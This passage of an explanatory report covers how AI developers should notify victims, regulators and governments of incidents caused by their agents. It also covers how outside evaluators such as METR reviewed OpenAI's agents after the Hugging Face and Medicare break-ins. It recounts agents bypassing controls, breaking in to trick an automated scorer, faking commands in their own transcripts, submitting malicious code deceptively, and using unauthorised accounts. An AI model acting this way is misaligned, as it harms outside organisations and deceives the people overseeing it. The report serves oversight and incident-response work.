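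| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| September 15, 6 p.m. | Services Australia took the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI's email described what the model had done on the server and what OpenAI had found no evidence of, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it called the matter a "security vulnerability", and it went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The staff then spent the first working days confirming that the weakness existed, as they might with a bug report from a stranger. If the email had described an intrusion by OpenAI's own agent, it might have gone to the people on call, though the released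 messages can't prove this.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also said, in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that staff saw the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts. Waiting for more facts could explain the 29 days between August 12 and the email, and looking for technical contacts could explain the choice of inbox.

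Neither reason explains the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in. It found the break-in while reviewing billions of test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations immediately and updates them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon gave the example of a later hack in New South Wales, which the company reported to the state government within 48 hours. This is one case, and the account is the company's own. Kwon credited the speed to the monitoring now done during model tests. Notification depends on such detection, so a promise to notify quickly is of little use if the company takes two months to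 discover an incident.

On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. It published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't see what the review concluded about the nine days it took for word of OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes mandatory reporting as settled policy, with legislation due in parliament in 2027. The recommendation is weaker, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes it as asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the document creates no new duty and sets no start date.

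### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have all passed reporting rules that name AI specifically. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the national authority | The deployer identifies a serious incident | Immediately | No, postponed |
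| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national authority | The provider establishes a likely causal link; the outer limit runs from when the provider or deployer becomes aware | Immediately, within 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not in practice, because the high-risk rules are postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code, the provider learns that its model was involved | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes; the code is voluntary |
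| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model, to a state office | The developer learns of the incident or, in the 2025 text, has reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours | No, starts January 1, 2027 |

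The EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act delayed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, is outside the postponed part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until those rules apply. The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

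Once Article 73 takes effect, the provider's 15-day limit for reporting a serious incident can run from the moment the deployer becomes aware of it, so a deployer that is slow to tell the provider could use up that time. If a hospital notices an incident on the 1st and tells the provider on the 12th, the provider may have only about four days left to investigate and report. The contract between them should therefore state how many hours the deployer has to make its first call to the provider.

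The laws differ on whether they cover models that a company never releases. California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, regardless of release, so its law can cover an incident with an internal model. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's law probably works the same way, since the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. They therefore probably don't cover a prototype like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in that attack, so a regulator could argue that the EU's reporting duty applied to that model's role.

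An incident involving a covered model may still not be reportable. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in injured nobody and involved no obvious deception of OpenAI, so it would probably not qualify. The EU code also has gaps. OpenAI's agents had filled a German wiki with their own material, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, this does not fit cleanly into the code's category of security breaches or its category of serious harm.

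More important for Services Australia and Hugging Face, none of the five duties requires a developer whose model has broken into an outside organisation to tell that organisation. The required reports go to authorities, or from the deployer to the provider. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU code. A company could comply with both the law and the code without telling the victim, who might then learn of the break-in from a regulator or never learn of it.

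UK and EU data protection law fills part of this gap. A company that handles personal data for another must report a breach to that company without undue delay. The company responsible for the data then has 72 hours to inform the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The wholesaler's wrong credit limits could count as a breach, because some of its customers may be individuals and the law covers unauthorised changes to personal data. The address-correction agent probably isn't high-risk and nobody was hurt, so the AI laws in the table wouldn't help the wholesaler. Its contract should therefore require the developer to notify it.

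### Early notice or confirmed notice

OpenAI waited because it wanted more facts. This can be reasonable, since a mistaken notice can make an organisation shut down a working service or blame the wrong company, or start a police inquiry before anyone knows who was responsible. Hugging Face had already gone to the police when it learned that OpenAI's models were behind the intrusion. Its chief executive then said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

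Sending many mistaken notices can also cause alarm fatigue among recipients. OpenAI has already informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

But waiting to notify the recipient leaves it exposed for longer. The weakness in the Medicare portal stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 34 of those days. Anyone else could have used it too. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours, compared with about two and a half years in the past, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. His figures are rough, but even a much slower attacker would have had time to exploit the portal.

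A late notice may also arrive after the recipient has deleted the logs it needs to check the sender's account. Services Australia's staff used their own logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. An agency that deletes its logs after 60 days could have done the same if OpenAI had written on August 12 (day 54), but not on September 10 (day 83). The sender rarely knows how long the recipient keeps its logs, so it should assume they may be deleted soon.

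A rough calculation can help weigh the staff time wasted on false alarms against the harm of late warnings. Suppose a developer finds 100 organisations whose systems its agents may have entered, and four more weeks of work would show that only 30 of the cases are real. If it notifies all 100 now, 70 organisations each waste perhaps a day of staff time. The other 30 are warned 28 days sooner, a total of 840 days, or 12 days of earlier warning for each day of wasted work. That seems worthwhile where the weakness is still open, though less so if the agent only read public pages.

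A developer can send a first notice before it understands the whole incident, as long as it has one fact the recipient can check, such as an account name, a time or a server address that should appear in the recipient's logs. Without such a detail, the recipient has nothing to look for, and the developer can reasonably keep investigating. Once the developer has one, 48 hours is a sensible maximum for sending the notice, since OpenAI met that limit in New South Wales. If the agent is still active or the weakness is still open, the developer should call within the hour.

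Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets a provider file an incomplete initial report and complete it later. Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to sending updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

Developers may still hesitate to report early if doing so exposes them to a fine. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, HeadTopics reports. But a careless company could then avoid penalties just by reporting promptly. Protection could therefore cover only what the company reports, and end if it hides facts or fails to look for them. A deadline that starts at discovery also favours careless companies, because it never begins if they don't search their records. A regulator could ask developers to review their agents' outside activity at fixed intervals,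 as OpenAI has begun to do for tests going back to November 2025.

### A first notice and its correction

Suppose that on Wednesday the clerk and the engineer find a second problem in the logs. The previous Thursday, the wholesaler's agent logged in to a parcel carrier's website with an account nobody had given it, apparently to look up an address. The carrier has no contract with the developer and has not noticed the login.

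The wholesaler should send the notice, because the agent acted under its authority, and the developer should check the technical details first. Two separate notices might look like two incidents. The carrier may have an inbox for security tips, but the wholesaler should also telephone and ask for the person on call. It could then send this:

> **Security incident: our AI agent entered your website without permission.** This is notice 1, sent on Wednesday at 11:20 London time, and our reference is PC-1. Please pass it to your security team's on-call contact. **We know** that an AI agent that we run logged in to your tracking site three times last Thursday between 15:04 and 15:19, using a customer account whose name ends in 7Q. Neither we nor the account's owner authorised this, and the owner knows about it. The agent has been off since Tuesday at 09:04. **We suspect** that it found the password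 in an email and viewed about 40 delivery addresses. **We don't know** whether it changed anything on your site or used other accounts. **Please reset that account's password now and keep your logs from last Thursday onwards.** We can give your team the agent's network address by phone. To check that this notice is genuine, you can call our main number, which you can find independently, and ask for the incident lead. We will write again by 17:00 today, even if we have nothing new.

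The first line states that someone has used the carrier's site without permission, which a heading about a vulnerability might not make clear. The carrier can look up each item under "Known". The list of unknowns matters because "we found no evidence of changes" can mean either that the wholesaler checked the relevant logs or that it had no such logs. If the wholesaler uses that phrase, it should say which logs it examined.

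Some of this will be wrong. By the afternoon the engineer has found older records, and the wholesaler sends a second notice:

> **Correction to our notice about PC-1 (Notice 2, Wednesday 16:40 London time).** Notice 1 said there were three logins, all on Thursday. There were five, and the first was on Wednesday at 16:10. We ask you to extend your log search and keep your logs from that Wednesday. We withdraw our suspicion that the password came from an email. It came from a note in our customer database, and we deleted the note after saving a copy as evidence. The agent viewed 46 delivery addresses, which we can list for you. We still don't know whether it changed anything on your site. We will send the next update by 12:00 tomorrow.

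The correction repeats the wrong statement so anyone who acted on it can see what to redo. The change that affects the carrier's work comes first. The correction should go to everyone who received notice 1, including any authority. If the wholesaler only edited an online version, the carrier might never search the extra day.

Hugging Face corrected its public account more than once, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It published a detailed reconstruction on July 27, and later edits changed the stated length of the attack and the description of the datasets. On July 30 it clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was using, had taken no part in OpenAI's deployment. Wrongly suggesting that someone was involved can do more harm than getting a date wrong, so a first notice should name third parties only if the recipient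 needs the name to protect itself.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

A notice to the victim doesn't inform other developers or the public, who may face the same problem. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for informing them, along with six reports on its models' behaviour. Misalignment here means behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

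Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a process in which any employee can flag a case. Investigators then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. Cases that need little further work should be published within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

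The slow track is the framework's main weakness because it can delay reports of the incidents that harm outsiders. A public report might come out within two weeks when an agent hides a mistake in a summary, while a report on a break-in at a government agency could wait indefinitely.

Publishing too soon can expose a weakness the victim has not yet repaired, which justifies OpenAI delaying the public report but not its notice to the victim. The framework could give the slow track two deadlines, such as 48 hours to tell the victim and 30 business days to publish at least the date, the type of behaviour and the reason for any further delay.

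The victim may also want a say in what becomes public. According to Information Age, staff in the Australian minister's office worried on September 18, after news reports about the framework, that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. A short veto is reasonable while the victim makes repairs, but an open-ended one would let an embarrassed agency hide the incident. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers weaknesses that OpenAI finds in others' software, does not commit to a strict publication timeline. It allows publication without the supplier's consent in certain cases, for example when there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the weakness or when the supplier has not acted diligently,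 and the same exceptions would suit break-ins.

OpenAI also decides by itself which track a case belongs on. The company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Until such criteria exist, outsiders can't tell whether a month without reports means that nothing happened or that every case went on the slow track. OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

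The framework is still better than OpenAI's previous practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI used to collect several cases before publishing, and will now publish some before it has fully corrected the behaviour. It also gives discovery dates for most of the first six cases. OpenAI published those from May 25 after 114 days, one from July 9 after 69 days, and one from August 9 after 38 days. If the framework had applied and its count began at discovery, a case that needed only a minor investigation would have been published after about 16 days. Outside readers can check the delay in every future report if OpenAI keeps including the discovery date.

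### When another government should hear

Most of the organisations in these cases were, or could have been, in a different country from the developer. A technical team repairing a website may not know that agents from the same company have entered sites elsewhere. In Australia, the security staff rated the incident as low impact and concentrated on repairs. On September 19, the minister's office asked whether the AI Safety Institute knew about the incident and was told that it did not.

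The technical rating was reasonable, since the agent had exposed little of value. But it measured only the damage to one website. The main reason to notify a government was what the behaviour implied about the model and other sites, which the rating did not cover.

The International Health Regulations set an older rule for telling other countries about unusual public health events. A government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak if at least two of these conditions are met: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

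A version for AI incidents might ask these questions:

1. Has the incident caused serious or irreversible harm?
2. Did the system get round a control that should have stopped it?
3. Did it affect an organisation in another country?
4. Could other copies of the same model, in use elsewhere, do the same?

Two yes answers would require the developer to notify a named contact in each affected government within 24 hours, as well as the affected organisation. The Medicare break-in would have scored at least two, because the agent bypassed a block and entered a site in another country. If no control failed and all the wholesaler's customers are local, its wrong credit limits would score only one yes, which is for the possibility of other copies of the new version making the same error. The visit by the wholesaler's agent to the parcel carrier might score two, although a government could do little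 with the news.

This example points to the most practical objection, the volume of reports. Agents routinely work across borders, and many run on the same few models, so the answer to the third and fourth questions would often be yes, even for trivial errors. A government that receives hundreds of minor reports may miss the important one. Requiring a yes to one of the first two questions would help, as would letting developers send minor cases together once a week.

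Countries have sometimes delayed reporting disease outbreaks because they feared trade restrictions, and a government that sees its AI companies as a strategic asset might also delay reporting an AI incident. The developer should therefore report directly to the affected country, without waiting for its own government's approval. That government may object that the report reveals weaknesses to a rival, so the first message can give the time, the site and the company responsible without explaining how the agent got in.

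Naming the company early also helps when the victim is a government, because an agency that finds an unexplained intruder in its systems may suspect a foreign state. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had attacked it, and a government in that position could go further than reporting the attack to the police.

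## Working with outside evaluators

A company that reports an incident involving its own AI system is describing its own failure, and the recipient can usually check only part of the report. Services Australia could confirm from its logs what OpenAI's agent had done to the Medicare portal, but not why. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's records can investigate such questions and publish a separate account.

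### When an evaluator is worth having

An hour into Tuesday's incident, the wholesaler and its developer still don't know whether Monday's edited instructions contributed to the new model version's errors. The answer may determine who pays for the damage, so each company has a financial interest in the result. An independent evaluator could test the old and new versions with the original and edited instructions, running each combination many times. If she has studied similar failures elsewhere, she may also know whether other models make the same mistake.

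Most incidents don't justify the expense of an outside evaluator. For example, correcting the wholesaler's 71 wrong limits costs only £284, at £4 a record. An evaluator is worth hiring when an incident has seriously harmed someone, or when the two companies can't agree on the cause and so can't agree to restart.

An outside evaluator needs a question she can answer from the records, such as "Would the new version have changed credit limits under Friday's instructions?" A question like "Was the developer careless?" invites an argument. She also needs records from both companies, staff who can explain how they selected those records, a secure place to work and permission to publish an unwelcome answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong. It also says they should hold no shares in the company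 they examine and not depend on it for money or operations.

### The METR and Redwood Research review

The fullest public example is a review of how OpenAI's agents behaved during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried it out at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the agreement to July 29, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days working at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen beforehand.

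The agreement set seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The reviewers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

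Forlini gives the period under review as July 7 to 13. It formally began on June 26, but almost every transcript the reviewers read was from July 7 or later. The on-call staff's decision on June 27 to let the test continue was within the formal period, but the review's questions did not cover it, and the public still has only OpenAI's account of it.

The reviewers could read the agents' main message board and transcripts of their work, including their chains of thought. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, but most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some seemed to end early. The reviewers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had to ask OpenAI for each set of data because they could not search its systems themselves, and they could not question the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

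| Visit | What OpenAI provided | What the reviewers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full message board late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | Answers about how staff had chosen the transcripts | How agents reasoned about ethics, and what kinds of message they sent; not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already seen, chosen by a simple search | Who wrote and read which messages, and how the large joint projects developed |

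After the first visit, the reviewers asked for broader data but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take a long time. On the second visit, the reviewers traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them. Their next draft warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the reviewers back to see more. The prospect of a published warning seems to have led OpenAI to give the reviewers data that they had not obtained through an ordinary request.

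On the third visit, the reviewers could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely author. With a sample that small, the true figure could be about 95%, but that is still far better than 30%. The reviewers also learned for the first time, from the extra transcripts, that agents had successfully faked some of the commands recorded in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such fakes, all apparently small tests. The reviewers also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was an agent's name.

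According to METR, most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, not to steal answers to their test, as many press accounts reported. This finding relies on an AI model's classification of the agents' motives, which the reviewers did not have time to check carefully.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The reviewers' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 of these word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained the research model.

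The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. This is useful because readers learn whether a gap matters without learning what was removed, but they still have to trust the reviewers' judgement. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), a Microsoft researcher's study of the same agents, points out that the full transcripts remain sealed, so other researchers see only what the reviewers selected and summarised.

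OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made changes in response. To their credit, METR's staff admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Evaluators will face the same pressure whenever a developer can choose not to invite them back.

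### Too much to read

The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, reading them all once would take about 583 hours, or about 24 eight-hour days for each of the three reviewers. They had six days. The estimate is also optimistic, since about 6,000 of the items were files and many messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without context.

The transcripts were far longer. There were about 1,300, and many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 working years. OpenAI eventually let the reviewers process 400 million tokens a minute with its model GPT-5.6 Sol. At that speed and average length, the model could process the whole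 set in just over three minutes.

Reading a random sample of transcripts would have answered some questions, but not those about rare behaviour. The reviewers wanted to know whether any agent had considered alerting a human. The model's search found between three and six that had, but none of them did it. If five of 1,300 transcripts contain such a thought, someone who reads 30 at random has an 89% chance of missing all five.

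The reviewers therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, and describe its failings at length. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

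GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out, and worried that reading the transcripts might make the model more likely to side with the other agents. The reviewers thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but said the review would have been impossible in the time they had without AI.

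An evaluator can test an AI model's analysis against facts that the model can't influence. For example, METR checked its estimates of when each action took place by asking OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. An evaluator could also hide 20 transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and count how many the model finds. Even if it finds all 20, it could still be missing up to about one case in seven, so people should also read some of the transcripts it has marked as harmless. Using another company's model would avoid having a participant judge its peers. If the transcripts can't leave the developer's premises, the evaluator could run an open-weight model on the developer's machines.

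### Called in, on call or embedded

OpenAI called in METR and Redwood after the event. A company could instead agree on access in advance and keep an evaluator on call, or embed evaluators permanently among its staff.

| Arrangement | When work can start | What the evaluator can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called in afterwards | After negotiations, nine days after discovery in OpenAI's case | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The developer sets the terms when it has most to lose |
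| On call | Within hours or days, if the contract says so | Records that the contract names | The contract may not fit an unexpected incident |
| Embedded | At once | Training, internal use and daily decisions | Evaluators may grow close to the staff they assess, and see little of a customer's side |

The nearest published example of access agreed in advance is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a review of several developers that METR plans to repeat periodically. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers approved which private facts could appear in the public one. The review shows that competing developers will accept common terms before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't show how fast an on-call evaluator could reach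 an incident.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for embedding evaluators. Outside evaluators have often seen only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The facts support this, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Apollo has an interest in embedding, as it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also concedes that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings do not influence the company's decisions.

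For the wholesaler and its developer, an on-call evaluator makes the most sense. An evaluator embedded at the developer wouldn't see the customer database, and one the developer chose after the damage would have trouble convincing the wholesaler. When they sign the contract, the two companies can name an evaluator they both accept, and neither can later withdraw the invitation because it dislikes the emerging findings. Embedding is better suited to the largest developers, whose internal models can do harm before any customer has used them.

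### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are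 built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI in the summer.

They apply only to the highest of three levels, and METR is so far the only evaluator at that level. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. "Independent evaluator" can therefore mean different things at the same company, so customers should check which level an assessment came from.

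Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard, and it seems unlikely to meet Anthropic's own condition about financial dependence unless the joint business is very small.

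On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Both claims can be true because the accord requires less than Altman promised.

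Staffing is also a problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners whose members rotate. The Hugging Face review supports his concern, since three people needed AI models to get through about a week of agent activity. METR's staff now also have to meet agreements with two developers.

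Documents are of limited use to outside evaluators if employees are afraid to explain them. Two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can prevent such disputes by giving staff a written list of the evaluators they may talk to and the subjects they may discuss.

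### Publishing soon without publishing errors

The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack sent OpenAI their first full draft on August 1, 25 days before publication. Publishing it then would have given the public an independent account much sooner, but that account would have lacked the faked commands and most of the relevant transcripts. The delay was worth it because OpenAI had already contained the agents and disclosed the attack. If the agents had still been active, waiting for a complete report would have been indefensible.

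Part of the delay came from confidentiality. OpenAI spent about ten of the 28 days between the agreement and publication reviewing successive drafts, although it was also collecting data during that time. A contract could give each company five working days to request removals, limit these to named categories, and let the evaluator publish if no request arrives. In a deployment incident, both the deployer and the developer need the right to request removals. The wholesaler should decide whether its customers' details stay in, since the developer has less reason to protect them and might use "customer data" as a pretext for removing something embarrassing.

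An evaluator who accepts no confidentiality will see very little, so some loss of independence is unavoidable. Whether the developer pays the evaluator affects independence less than whether it can decide not to invite them back. METR took no fee from OpenAI and still felt pressure to keep developers willing to work with it. Appointing evaluators for fixed terms of several years, which the developer can't end because of a critical report, would relieve that pressure better than having them work unpaid.

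### Who receives an urgent warning, and who answers it

An evaluator may find something that can't wait for a report. Suppose the wholesaler's evaluator, reading the developer's records on Thursday, sees that 12 other customers are still using the faulty version, which everyone thought the developer had withdrawn two days earlier. The published accounts of evaluators' agreements don't appear to specify whom she should call, and the CNBC report lists the reporting structure among the open questions.

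She should call the incident commander and the lead of whichever company can stop the danger. Here that is the developer's lead, who must answer her. If the danger were in the wholesaler's systems, the wholesaler's lead would have to answer. One named person should be responsible for answering, because a warning sent to a committee or a shared inbox may go unanswered while everyone assumes somebody else has dealt with it.

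An embedded evaluator may notice a danger before anyone has declared an incident and appointed a commander. The evaluator should then warn the on-call security staff and an executive outside the team that runs the test. In the spring and early summer, two groups at OpenAI saw the agents' message board, but the company's leaders did not understand what it meant. An evaluator who reported only to one of those groups might also have failed to make the leaders understand.

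If a system is still doing damage, 30 minutes is a reasonable limit for an answer. The lead should say what the company will stop and when, or explain in writing why it won't stop anything. If no answer comes, the company should pause the system, as OpenAI now expects its own staff to do when they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. A refusal should go to the board. Involving directors has some precedent. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve some of the company's risk reports.

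An outside evaluator shouldn't have the power to order a stop, because she would later have to judge her own decision. Any warning she gives may also be wrong, particularly if it relies on an AI model's reading of the records, so she should include the request identifiers or log entries behind it and say whether a person has checked them.

An outside evaluator's confidentiality agreement needs an exception for warning people in danger. The Hugging Face review did not cover whether the agents had attacked organisations unconnected with that break-in, but a reviewer reading their transcripts could have found evidence of such an attack. The evaluator should tell the developer first and ask it to notify the victim. If it hasn't done so within 24 hours, she should be free to notify the victim herself, giving the time of the attack and the account involved, and to inform the responsible authority.
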